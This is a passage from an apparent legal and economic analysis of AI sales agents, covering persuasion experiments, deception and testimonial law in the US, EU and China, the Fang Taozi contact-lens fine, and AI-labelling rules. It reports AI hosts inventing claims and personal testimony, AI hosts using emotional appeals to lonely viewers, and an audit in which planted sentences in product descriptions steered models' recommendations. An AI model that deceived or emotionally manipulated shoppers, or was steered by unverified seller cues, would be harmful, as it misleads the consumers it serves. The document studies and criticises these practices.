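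There is much less evidence on voice sales. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) cites research by Sun and colleagues in which voice shopping assistants made it easier to get information and increased spending. Shoppers choose to use those assistants. An agent that makes unsolicited calls has to get people's attention first, and it could be more or less effective.

### Paying more

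A shopper can end up paying more because the agent leads her to a more expensive product, because she buys more items, or because the seller charges her more for the same thing. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal tested the first possibility in a laboratory with 265 people and real purchases. Each person had 15 euros to buy a piece of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever was left. One group used ordinary online search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive items within the budget.

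People who used a chatbot spent more than those who searched, and the steered group spent the most, on average over one euro more than the search group. Zac and Gal found no meaningful difference in quality, which they judged by Amazon users' ratings. Ratings are a crude guide to how long a T-shirt will last, so the more expensive products may have been better in ways the ratings missed. Chatbot users reported less trust and found the task harder, so they had not been charmed into spending more. Part of the reason seems to be that the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more, while Amazon's own search favours best-sellers.

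The grocery experiment may show a similar effect. If revenue rose by 86 percent on 25 percent more items, each item sold brought in almost 50 percent more on average, perhaps because the host's answers led viewers to choose more expensive goods. But Fang and colleagues found little change in spending per buyer on the cross-border platform. There is therefore some evidence that AI advice raises spending, but it is inconsistent, and the clearest case is small.

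No AI agent in these experiments could charge one shopper more than another. Fang and colleagues held prices fixed, and Javo's filter blocked any price or discount that did not match the site's own data.

### How far the results reach

Most of the choices in the controlled experiments involved low stakes, such as an eBook, a few pence, a hypothetical pension or a T-shirt. Buyers may check more carefully when choosing a mortgage or a car, but they may also depend more on advice, and sellers have more reason to train their agents well. The website trial included hotels and furniture shops with average orders above 500 dollars, but it had only 3 to 12 sites per industry, so its estimate for any single industry is too rough to show whether the effect differs for expensive purchases.

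Online panels also leave out many of the people regulators worry about. About three-quarters of the eBook readers used AI assistants at least a few times a week, and only 6 percent were 65 or older.

No one in the eBook or fund experiments returned for a second conversation. Viewers might come to trust a host who is there every night more than a stranger, or they might learn to discount the sales talk. Line 6 of the script relies entirely on a history between host and viewer, and experiments on emotional appeals by companion chatbots come closer to that situation than any of these shopping studies. Fang's chatbot dates from 2023, and developers have released stronger models since the eBook and fund experiments, so repeating the studies today might produce larger effects.

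### When the buyer is software

Some shoppers now ask an AI system to choose for them, so sellers can aim their persuasion at the software. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* is a theoretical paper that assumes an AI agent observes how much a consumer will pay for quality and picks the best product for her. This spares her the distorted comparisons people make when one feature catches their eye, but firms may change their prices in response and take back part of her gain.

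In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026), Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo tested how easily a seller can influence which product a model recommends. They reported 113,472 trials with seven language models. In each trial, a model had to recommend one of two headphones, or one of two coffee machines, to a customer. The two products had the same price, rating and specifications. The only difference was a sentence in one description, such as "Recommended by audio experts" or "Only a few left in stock", which is close to line 3 of the knee-cream script.

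Many added sentences get the model to recommend a product almost every time, so counting recommendations is a poor way to compare the sentences' strength. The researchers therefore raised the product's price in steps, up to 26 percent above its rival's, until the model recommended it only half the time. They call the premium at that point the sentence's price-equivalent. At equal prices, six kinds of wording each got the product recommended in at least 95 percent of trials, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. For 100-dollar headphones, the weakest wording would offset a price difference of 1.60 dollars and the strongest 21.40 dollars.

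Some of this influence may be reasonable. A true statement that 10,000 customers chose a product is informative, and a careful human shopper might pay a little extra for that product. But the models also responded to differences in wording that carried no information. When one product's description said that 9 out of 10 buyers keep it and the other's said that 1 out of 10 returns it, the positive version earned one of the largest premiums, though both state the same fact. The models also favoured whichever product came first, so a platform can influence the choice just by ordering the list.

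The audit involved only two products and one reply, and the models were not told what the customer wanted. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, were already old. A current agent with a detailed brief and access to reviews might be harder to persuade. The models in the audit had only the two product descriptions and could not check them, so a false claim about stock or sales would have worked as well as a true one.

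## False claims and invented experience

Like the language models that chose between headphones, a person watching a livestream often has only the seller's description and cannot check it before buying. Deception law lets her rely on that description by holding the seller responsible for it. In the United States and the European Union, authorities generally do not have to prove that the seller meant to mislead anyone, which makes it easier for them to act when a language model wrote the claim.

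### The tests for deception

The FTC (1983) set out the American test for deception in a policy statement that still guides its cases. A seller's statement, omission or conduct is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC does not need to show that any buyer believed the claim.

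The reasonable consumer has some common sense. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker elsewhere can still use the name. But a claim that misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers is deceptive even if most understand it correctly. If a seller targets a particular group, such as older people or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react.

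The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, quoting a court's phrase about examining "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Small print may therefore fail to correct a false headline, and pictures can mislead as much as words. A money-back guarantee is no defence, because buyers spend time and money returning goods.

Article 6 of the UCPD prohibits misleading actions, in which a trader gives false information, or presents true information deceptively, about listed subjects, including a product's benefits, availability and price. Article 7 prohibits misleading omissions, such as hiding information that a consumer needs for an informed decision. Both articles apply only if the practice is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision she would not otherwise have made. The EU's Court of Justice has counted entering a shop as such a decision, so tapping a product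 link in a stream probably counts too.

The UCPD describes the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. Neither the average consumer nor the FTC's reasonable consumer is a statistical average, and officials can often decide without a survey how either would understand an advertisement.

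Article 28 of China's Advertising Law defines a false advertisement as one that deceives or misleads consumers with false or misleading content, and then lists specific cases. One is a statement about matters such as performance, quality, price or sales that is inaccurate and substantially influences the decision to buy. Another is an invented effect of using the product, and here the article does not separately require that the claim influence the buyer.

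The Advertising Law covers only some live pitches. Huld explains that a livestream counts as advertising when an influential person other than the seller recommends the goods in it. A merchant's own AI host may not qualify while live, although an edited clip of the same pitch would. The livestream measures still prohibit false or misleading information about the goods in any shopping stream.

### Proof and puffery

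Sellers in the United States need objective evidence for a factual claim before they make it, which the FTC calls a "reasonable basis". If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of evidence, as in "studies show", the FTC expects the seller to have at least that much. A claim made without evidence is deceptive even if it later turns out to be true, because most factual claims imply that the seller has grounds for them.

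Elsewhere, the duty to prove a claim usually arises once an authority challenges it. Under Article 12 of the UCPD, courts and authorities may require a trader to prove a factual claim and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader fails. Guangzhou's market regulator (广州市市场监督管理局) describes a similar case in which a software company advertised its product as the first in China to overcome a technical obstacle but could produce no evidence. A district regulator fined the company 350,000 yuan for that claim and for overstating what the software could do automatically.

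AI hosts that write their own replies make it hard for sellers to meet the American duty to have proof before making a claim, because a model can make up claims during the stream, as Ottilie's sometimes did.

Sellers do not have to prove puffery. The FTC generally does not pursue obvious exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and the UCPD likewise allows statements that sellers do not mean literally. Context can remove this protection. When a company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the FTC rejected the puffery defence because the phrase made the company's grossly exaggerated claims about the antenna more believable.

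The assumption that nobody takes vague praise seriously may be too generous to sellers. The persuasive eBook chatbots relied heavily on superlatives and emotional language, although Salvi and colleagues did not measure the effect of that praise separately.

### The knee-cream lines

The claim "It rebuilds cartilage in two weeks" is the easiest to challenge. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about health or effectiveness are material. In the EU, the claim misstates the results a buyer can expect. In China, it misstates the product's performance, and advertisers of ordinary goods may not claim to treat disease at all. The FTC is slower to act over cheap goods that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because a buyer can't tell whether a cream has rebuilt her cartilage.

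"Only nine jars left" is an express claim about supply, not quality, and the FTC assumes that companies do not make claims they expect consumers to ignore. The UCPD covers misleading claims about a product's availability, and Chinese law covers false information about sales. A seller could make the line literally true by releasing nine jars to the stream and keeping thousands in the warehouse. Viewers would still think the cream was running out, so the claim should still count as deceptive under the overall-impression test.

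"You deserve to feel young again" is puffery if the host says nothing else. But if it follows a promise to rebuild cartilage, viewers with sore knees may reasonably hear it as part of that promise, as the FTC reasoned about the antenna. If the seller deleted the lines about cartilage and using the cream every morning, this line would probably comply with all three laws.

The lie about the family farm is harder to call material, because the buyer gets the cream she ordered at the price she agreed to. The usual examples of material claims concern a product's performance, features, safety, price or effectiveness. A seller could argue that a story about the farm does not change what the buyer is paying for.

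The FTC's statement contains a good answer to this argument. It equates materiality with injury, and it finds injury if consumers would have chosen differently without the deception. A viewer who bought only out of pity would have kept her money had she known the truth. The FTC also takes consumers' preferences as given, so a seller cannot object that pity is a poor reason to buy a cream. A footnote cites a legal commentary on misrepresentation that treats some "sentimental considerations" as material even when they don't affect the finances of a deal. The commentary also treats a fact as material if the speaker knows that a particular listener is likely to care about it because of her own peculiarities. That rule would fit an agent that had learned from a viewer's messages that she grew up on a farm.

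Article 6 of the UCPD also fits the farm story fairly well, because it covers claims about the trader's assets and the motives for the commercial practice. The directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair also deals with pleas about a seller's livelihood. The Chinese list in Article 28 has no obvious place for a seller's hardship, which leaves the general ban on deceiving consumers with false content. The "Xiaohai" accounts on Douyin relied on a similar story. *AI“演员”方桃子被罚的背后* (宋, 2026) reports that the AI character tearfully told viewers he was one order short in a sales contest. Many clicked the link to supply the "last order". Douyin dealt with the accounts itself before anyone had to decide whether the story was false advertising.

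### An AI actress recommends contact lenses

If an AI sales agent says "I use it every morning and my knees stopped aching," the claim is false because the agent has no body. A Chinese regulator has punished a business over a very similar claim.

Fang Taozi is the heroine of *The Laid-off Girl*, an AI-made drama that premiered on Douyin on 12 June 2026. It follows a small-town woman who moves to a city to become a model. Its director gave her freckles, dark circles and patchy foundation, according to 凤凰网's *“戴了一天很舒服”，没有眼睛的AI演员代言美瞳被罚6.8万* (2026). Two days after the premiere, the company that operates the character opened a personal account for her. The account shows her cooking, exercising and buying flowers, and has gained more than 550,000 followers.

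The AI actress Fang Taozi's first paid advertisement was for Nutnutlook coloured contact lenses. Sixth Tone's *An AI Actress Sold Contact Lenses. China Isn’t Buying It* describes a scene in which a friend complains that her lenses hurt. Fang replies that her own are comfortable even after a whole day, then offers the friend a box from her handbag and says that one can blink without worry. The video drew more than 70,000 likes, and the brand promoted "Fang Taozi's" lenses in its own livestream. Sales passed 100,000 units, though some buyers may never have seen the video.

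Viewers objected that a character without eyes could not know how a lens feels. In early August the operator took the video down and admitted it had not understood the rules for advertising medical devices. The market regulator in Panyu, a district of Guangzhou, opened a case on 11 August and fined the operator 68,288 yuan on 13 November.

The regulator gave two grounds. Coloured lenses belong to China's highest-risk class of medical device, so an advertisement for them needs official approval before publication, and the operator had none. The regulator also found that the advertisement was false because the operator had invented the effects of using the product.

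徐 (2026) reports in *AI虚拟人“方桃子”称美瞳“戴一天很舒服”，运营方被罚68288元* that the regulator applied the third paragraph of Article 55 of the Advertising Law, which covers businesses that make or publish false advertisements for others. The fine equalled the advertising fee, which the client had not yet paid. Fines under that paragraph are normally three to five times the fee, so the regulator seems to have reduced this one, perhaps because the operator had withdrawn the video quickly. The fee was less than half the lowest price on Fang's public rate card.

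The regulator imposed one penalty for both grounds, so the size of a fine for invented experience alone is unknown. Neither ground depended on the speaker being software. Li Haiquan, a lawyer in Shanghai, told 凤凰网 that a human star who praised the lenses without having worn them would have broken the same rule.

### Can an AI character be an endorser?

The Advertising Law defines an endorser as a person or organization, other than the advertiser, that recommends goods in its own name or image. Endorsers may not recommend products they have not used. Article 16 bans endorsers from advertisements for medical treatment, medicines and medical devices. Regulators apply this ban to influencers as well as film stars. 福建省市场监管局 (2023), the market regulator of Fujian province, describes a dental clinic that paid a 27,000-yuan fine for hiring an internet celebrity to promote teeth straightening.

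If Fang counts as an endorser, her advertisement broke both restrictions, and she could never lawfully endorse any product, because she can never use one. If she does not count, a seller can avoid both restrictions by replacing a human endorser with a generated one. 中国宁波网's *“AI演员方桃子代言美瞳广告”被罚6.82万* (2026) carries a commentary warning that AI figures create this loophole because they resemble endorsers without legally being endorsers.

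Chinese lawyers and scholars disagree about how to close this gap. 耿 (2026), in *“方桃子”被罚，企业运营AI虚拟人广告的边界在哪？*, reads the definition of an endorser literally and argues that a generated figure cannot be one because it has no legal personality. It may still appear in advertisements and present verifiable facts. The virtual figure AYAYI, for example, showed the exterior and dashboard of a Porsche without claiming to have driven it. Yang Guowei, a lawyer in Qingdao, gives similar advice in 陈 and 朱's *AI演员“方桃子”首个美瞳代言广告被罚* (2026), saying that AI figures should introduce products and leave accounts of personal experience to people.

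Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences goes further, telling 吴 that AI figures may not endorse products because they cannot try them. Zhu Wei, a law professor who advises the China Advertising Association, objects to a blanket rule. In 宋's report, Zhu distinguishes a wholly invented character from the authorized digital double of a real celebrity, who remains responsible for what the double says. Zhu would not simply disqualify invented characters either, since the law's drafters did not have them in mind. On this view, the missing approval was enough to justify the Panyu fine.

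Li Haiquan looks at the effect on the audience instead of the speaker's status, so the restrictions apply to any figure that serves to recommend or vouch for a product, whether or not there is a person behind it. This reading closes the loophole, but it stretches a definition that covers only persons and organizations.

The Panyu regulator did not have to choose between these views, because the ban on invented effects of use applies to an advertisement no matter who speaks in it. The choice would matter if a generated actress recommended contact lenses in an approved advertisement without claiming to have worn them. Whether Article 16 prohibits that advertisement depends on whether she is an endorser.

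### Generated doctors and borrowed faces

A generated speaker can also be given a false profession. 吴 found many AI figures on Chinese platforms presented as medical workers and used to promote medicines and health products for eye disease and greying hair, sometimes with staged laboratory experiments. 程 reports that one product sold to clear blocked blood vessels was a string of wrist beads, and that a supposed cure for *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, was an ordinary probiotic. Li Xu, a life scientist at the University of Science and Technology of China, warns that heart patients who trust such products may stop taking their medicine.

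Sellers also use fake experts to promote everyday goods. 宋 reports that Zhou Yue, a shopper in Chengdu, bought three boxes of nappies after watching a woman in a white coat introduce herself as a researcher at a national laboratory. The researcher was a fake made from a template for producing such experts in bulk. The nappies absorbed poorly and left the baby's skin red.

Deception law is well suited to false claims of expertise, because a qualification either exists or does not. The FTC generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, since consumers have good reason to rely on it. For medicines and medical devices, China's Advertising Law prohibits recommendations that use the name or image of a doctor, expert or patient. An AI-generated doctor falls under this ban more easily than under the law's definition of an endorser, because the ban covers images.

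Some sellers copy a real person's face. Accounts on several platforms used a likeness of the actress Wu Yue to sell cosmetics with offers such as "buy one, get thirty". In October 2025, a regulator in Beijing's Haidian district dealt with a company that had faked a video of a state television host recommending an ordinary fish-oil food as a remedy for dizziness and numb limbs. In Datong, police detained a man who had used an AI likeness of Cheng Li-wun, chair of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, to sell goods by livestream, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Celebrity Likeness in Livestream Sales Leads to Detention*.

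Sellers faked celebrity endorsements before they had generative AI. In 2022, an online shop in Fujian advertised slimming patches with photographs of television presenters and the beauty host Li Jiaqi, none of whom had endorsed the product. The regulator found that this false information substantially influenced buyers and fined the shop 200,000 yuan. AI adds the celebrity's voice and moving face, which probably makes the endorsement more convincing but does not change the legal question.

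An authorized copy, by contrast, can pass on a real person's experience. If Luo Yonghao has used a kettle for a year and his avatar says so with his permission, the statement may be true. A shop assistant who uses the knee cream could likewise let an avatar with her face repeat her testimony. The seller would have to make sure that a language model did not add to what she said.

### What each testimonial rule does with "I use it every morning"

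The Endorsement Guides, one of two sets of American rules on testimonials, explain how the FTC applies its general ban on deception to recommendations. They are not binding law, so the FTC must still prove deception in each case. In its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the FTC extended the term "endorser" to anything that appears to be an individual, group or institution, intending to include virtual influencers and reviewers who do not exist. American regulators can therefore avoid much of the Chinese argument about legal personality.

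Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, a spokesperson who does not claim to speak from opinion or experience is not an endorser. An AI host that lists a cream's ingredients would probably fall outside the Guides, but saying "I use it every morning" makes it an endorser. An endorsement may not need words. The FTC's examples include a paid streamer who implicitly recommends a video game by appearing to enjoy it, so an AI host that sighs with relief while rubbing the cream into its knee might be endorsing it.

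*General considerations*, a section of the Guides in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires that an endorser presented as a user of the product actually use it. The advertiser is liable for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser is not, which matters when the endorser is software. Advertising agencies are also liable if they help create a claim that they know, or should know, is deceptive. Another provision covers testimonials that use a different person's picture. If an advertisement for an acne treatment pairs real customers' testimonials with pictures of models who have near-perfect skin, the pictures exaggerate the results. A generated face could do the same in an advertisement for skin cream.

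A binding rule on fake reviews and testimonials has been in full effect since October 2024. The rule, whose text is attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), bars businesses from creating a testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the speaker exists, whether she used the product, or what her experience was. A testimonial from an AI-generated knee-cream customer violates all three parts. Officials plainly had such cases in mind, since their summary of the rule mentions AI-generated fake reviews, as NutraIngredients' *FTC announces Final Rule banning fake reviews and testimonials* (2024) reports. Businesses that knowingly break the rule risk civil penalties, and the maximum was $53,088 per violation in December 2025.

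The rule on testimonials covers only messages that consumers are likely to take as a real customer's or celebrity's experience. A seller could argue that viewers recognize an AI host as a presenter and do not think it has bought anything. That defence would be stronger if viewers knew the host was generated, which is one reason labels matter. It could also be difficult to prove that the operator knew about a false testimonial. No person had read Ottilie's story about the boyfriend before it went out, but an operator who knew that Chen had trained the system to give such testimony could hardly claim not to have expected it.

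The UCPD ban on fake reviews, added by a 2019 amendment, forbids traders to submit or commission false consumer reviews or endorsements. It covers a generated customer who praises the cream in a review, and probably one who does so in a video. Whether it covers a host who looks like a presenter is less clear. If it does not, the authority can use the ordinary test for misleading actions, which requires showing that the claim would affect the average consumer's decision.

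| Rule | When it reaches an AI host | Result for "I use it every morning and my knees stopped aching" |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Endorsement Guides | The host appears to be someone speaking from opinion or experience | Deceptive, because the host never used the cream; the advertiser is liable |
| FTC rule on reviews and testimonials | Viewers are likely to take the host for a customer or celebrity who used the product | A violation, with civil penalties if the business knew or should have known |
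| UCPD ban on fake reviews | The host poses as a consumer; unclear for a presenter | Prohibited if the ban applies; otherwise probably a misleading action |
| Article 28 of China's Advertising Law | The pitch counts as advertising; the host's legal status does not matter | A false advertisement, because the seller invented an effect of use |

These rules might treat the Fang Taozi advertisement differently. In the Guides, the FTC says that a television commercial in which two unidentified shoppers discuss a detergent is not an endorsement because the conversation is obviously fictional. An American company could argue that a scene between two characters from an AI drama is just as obviously fictional. The argument would be weaker for Fang than for the shoppers, because she has a name, an account that shows her daily life and hundreds of thousands of followers. Even if the argument succeeded,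 the company would need proof that the lenses are comfortable all day.

### "It feels moist"

Some sentences are harder to classify. Yan Xiaoqing, who directs a digital advertising research institute in Zhejiang, gave 程 two example remarks about a cosmetic. "It feels moist" is a subjective impression, while "I wore it for a day and my skin became moist" describes an experience that someone could check. Yan adds that the same sentence has a different factual basis when an AI figure says it than when a person does.

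An AI host that says "I wore it for a day and my skin became moist" is making a false claim unless it speaks for a real user. The claim describes a test that never happened and implies that the cream works over a whole day. Wu Yong'an, a judge's assistant at the Hangzhou Internet Court, thinks such claims of personal testing may amount to inventing effects of use, for which the operator is responsible.

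"It feels moist" could mean that the host has felt the cream or that the cream has a moist texture. Li Huaisheng of the China University of Political Science and Law would probably choose the first meaning, because Li regards even a digital human's praise for the taste of food as potentially false advertising. The Chinese wording of Yan's example, which begins with "I feel", supports that view. But the label on a jar can also call a cream silky, and readers understand this only as a description of its texture.

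The FTC generally does not pursue claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, but it can act against an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold. A human host who has never touched a cream expresses such an opinion by saying "I find it moist". An AI host has no skin to feel the cream, so the same objection applies whenever it presents a sensation as its own. "This cream has a moist texture" avoids the problem if the seller can show that people who tried it agree.

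Sellers can replace most invented testimony with a product claim backed by evidence, such as "In our test, volunteers' skin was still moist after a day." Claims like this would give shoppers better information, but sellers may resist them because they sound less like a friend's advice.

### Where deception law works well

Deception law works well when an investigator can check a claim against something outside the conversation, such as a laboratory result, a warehouse record, a medical licence or the fact that the speaker has no body. The regulator does not have to decide what an AI character is, and a business cannot blame its software. The Panyu regulator took about three months from opening a case to imposing a fine, using provisions that the legislature wrote without AI hosts in mind.

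Regulators can find it harder to identify the business behind a fake testimonial than to prove the testimonial false. 程 reports that sellers who publish fake testimonials in bulk mostly use throwaway accounts, registered under an identity from another region or as a small business. When complaints arrive, they abandon the account and start another. Platforms hesitate to block every mention of "personally tested" because that would also block honest reviewers. Because fake testimonials are so cheap to make, occasional fines for the operators regulators can identify may not deter the rest.

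Sellers can also persuade without making false claims, as the eBook chatbots mostly did. The knee-cream host can do the same when it tells a woman who lives alone that it would miss her. An authority could perhaps call that a lie, since software has no feelings, but it would have to prove that the viewer believed the host had them or was likely to. Even if she knows the host is artificial, its warm message might still persuade her to buy.

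## Labels that say "AI" or "sponsored"

Lawmakers who worry that shoppers will mistake software for a person have mostly responded by requiring a label. A label could disclose three different things. An identity label shows that a machine is speaking, and a sponsorship label shows that somebody paid for the recommendation. A persuasion notice would show that the system is trying to change the shopper's choice, for instance because the seller instructed it to favour one brand or trained it on orders.

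Most existing disclosure duties concern identity or sponsorship. The FTC says endorsers should disclose a connection with the seller that their audience would not expect. The UCPD treats hiding a practice's commercial purpose as a misleading omission, and Chinese law requires advertisements to be recognizable as advertising. Labeling a shopping livestream as advertising adds little, since the price and purchase link already show viewers that it is selling something. Viewers cannot see whether the operator tuned the host's replies to increase orders, and an "AI" or "sponsored" label would not reveal it.

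### China

China's general AI-labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The measures cover visible labels, which users can plainly perceive, and hidden ones in the file's data. A company that supplies a video generator must put a visible label on the opening frame and near the player, and may add others in the middle and at the end, according to the state broadcaster's summary. A chatbot's label can go in the text or beside it on the screen. The hidden label identifies the content as AI-generated and gives the service supplier and a content number. Anyone who publishes the content online must declare it as AI-generated and use the platform's labelling function.

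A viewer who joins a livestream late misses a label shown only in the opening frame. Since 1 February 2026, Article 37 of the livestream measures has solved this problem by requiring a continuous reminder.

If an operator omits the label, the market regulator first orders it to add one by a deadline. The regulator can impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if the operator refuses or the case is serious. An operator can therefore stream without a label until an inspector notices, then add one and often pay no fine.

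### The European Union

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act a few days earlier and postponed some of its other deadlines, but according to the law firm COBALT, it did not change this one. Only makers of generative systems already on the market got extra time, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable marks to their output.

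The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets each transparency duty. A company that supplies a system meant to interact with people must design it so that users learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest. The company can skip the notice if this is obvious, but the Commission limits that exception to cases that leave almost no doubt. Neither calling the system an "assistant" nor including a sentence in the terms and conditions is enough.

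One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders when users are elderly or distressed, want health advice, or may become attached to the system. The system must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. Of the rules here, this one comes closest to requiring a persuasion notice, because a shopper who knows that the agent works for the seller can guess whose interests it will favor, but she still does not learn what the seller told it to do.

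The duty to give notice in conversation does not cover every AI host. The Commission does not count simple rule-based replies as AI, so the duty may not apply to a host that only matches keywords to prepared answers. It also does not apply to a human host who reads out answers that an AI system drafted.

A host with an AI-generated face will usually need a label anyway, because a separate duty requires anyone who uses AI to make a deep fake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as generated content that resembles existing people, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads "existing" to include anyone who could plausibly exist, so a realistic invented presenter counts. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical may use a more discreet label, but in the Commission's examples this option is not available for a teleshopping-style video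 with simulated consumers or a synthetic influencer who tests a sponsored product. A notice at the start is not enough if viewers are likely to arrive partway through.

Fines for breaking these duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. A brand does not have to label a video if it hires an agency and does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI. A platform that only carries the video does not have to label it either.

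Article 50 also requires notice of emotion recognition, but the Act limits that term to systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The requirement therefore doesn't cover a sales host that infers from typed comments that a viewer is lonely.

### The United States

In the United States, duties to disclose AI in selling come mainly from the states. New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since 9 June 2026, requires a business that creates an advertisement for its goods or services to conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer it actually knows is in the advertisement (New York State Senate, *An act to amend the general business law*, 2025). The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) stresses that the duty depends on the performer's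 presence, so an advertisement that misleads nobody still needs the label.

New York's law defines a synthetic performer as one that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognizable as any identifiable one. An invented host therefore needs a label, but an avatar of Luo Yonghao would not, at least for viewers who know him. The law exempts audio advertisements, so it does not cover a generated voice in a radio spot. New York was the only state with such a rule when it took effect, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Actors, Real Penalties*.

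Other state laws cover conversations. California's bot law dates from 1 July 2019, according to Ungovr, a tracker of AI legislation. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee summarizes the law as forbidding the use of a bot online with the intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity, to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication and so encourage a purchase. A prosecutor must therefore show more than a failure to disclose the bot, and a seller who does disclose it is not liable under this law. A bill to amend the law stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025).

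Maine has a simpler test that does not require proof of intent to deceive. Since 24 September 2025, businesses that use chatbots to communicate with consumers have had to disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable consumer could not tell, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025).

California has since adopted a similar test for large companies. The governor signed a bill on customer service chatbots on 28 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives its text. The bill covers businesses with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, and its definition of customer service includes dealing with prospective customers about a sale. These businesses may not present a chatbot as human, must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled, and must offer customers a way to reach a human agent. Penalties are up to 5,000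 dollars for a first violation and 10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can sue. The law does not specify a start date, so under California's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that apart from New York's, the state laws appear to cover only one-to-one exchanges between chatbots and consumers. It is hard to say which laws apply to an AI livestream host that answers comments in front of thousands of people. New York's law probably covers it as an advertisement. Maine's might cover its replies to individual viewers, though a court would have to decide whether those are conversations.

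| Rule | In force | Who must label | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI service companies, and users who publish the output | Files supplied unlabelled at the user's request, until published |
| China, livestream measures, Article 37 | 1 February 2026 | The room operator | Private chats and recorded advertisements |
| EU, Article 50, interactive systems | 2 August 2026 | The company that supplies the system | Rule-based replies; cases where AI is obvious |
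| EU, Article 50, deep fakes | 2 August 2026 | The business that uses AI to make the content | Brands without control over the AI; platforms |
| New York, synthetic performers | 9 June 2026 | The business that creates the advertisement | Likenesses of recognizable people; audio advertisements |
| California, bot law | 1 July 2019 | Anyone who would otherwise mislead buyers with a bot | Bots used without intent to deceive |
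| Maine, chatbot law | 24 September 2025 | Businesses that use bots with consumers | Bots that nobody would take for a person |
| California, AB 1609 | 1 January 2027 | Businesses with revenue above 500 million dollars | Smaller sellers |

Eichen and Leong (2026) count eleven states that had passed chatbot laws of broadly similar structure by June 2026. Their list omits Maine, which also imposes a relevant duty, so the total number of states with one is higher. A seller with customers nationwide may find it easier to show everyone the same notice than to work out who is entitled to one.

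### What labels do to sales

The classic evidence that an identity label reduces sales is a loan-renewal experiment that Luo and colleagues published in 2019. A financial company telephoned more than 6,200 customers, randomly assigning each to a human caller or a voice bot. Both followed a tightly structured script. Some bots disclosed that they were bots before the conversation, some only later, and some not at all. Disclosure at the start cut purchases by 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

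That experiment is now seven years old, and most of those customers had probably never had a useful conversation with a machine. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found no such penalty in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and randomly attributed it to an AI, a human expert or nobody. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the label made no significant difference. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, so the result wasn't due to people missing or doubting the label. But the participants were reading an argument about policy and weren't being asked for money.

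Labels may affect advertisements differently. In *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness* (2025), Lee, Todri and colleagues found that advertisements made entirely by AI drew about 19 percent more clicks than those by human designers, but became less effective when viewers learned that AI was involved. If the same holds for presenters, a seller could benefit from using an AI-generated face but lose some of that benefit by disclosing it.

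Sponsorship labels have so far done less. In the eBook experiments, they made no clear difference to what readers chose.

Prejudice against machines could explain why an identity label did so much more damage in the loan calls, and it fits the low ratings customers gave the disclosed bot. Customers with more experience of AI also reacted less strongly, which suggests that the penalty should have shrunk as chatbots became common. The policy experiment is consistent with that, but it differs from the loan calls in so many ways that time is only one possible reason for the different result.

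Labels probably also reduce sales more when customers can leave. A customer who hears "I am a bot" at the start of an unsolicited call can hang up before the pitch begins, and Luo and colleagues found that later disclosure hurt sales less. The eBook readers had signed up for a study and had to pick a book, so a label could only change which one they picked. I expect "Sponsored" to reduce sales more on a real shopping site, where shoppers can close the page in a second.

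A third explanation is that shoppers can do little with the information. A "Sponsored" label reveals the seller's interest, but it doesn't rebut any of the arguments for the book or describe the other four more fairly. Readers who saw the labels were about twice as good at spotting sponsored books, but most still chose one. Similarly, in the fund experiment, a warning about a possible bonus did not make investors less likely to follow the chatbot. People with more to lose might use the information better.

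### Removing the label

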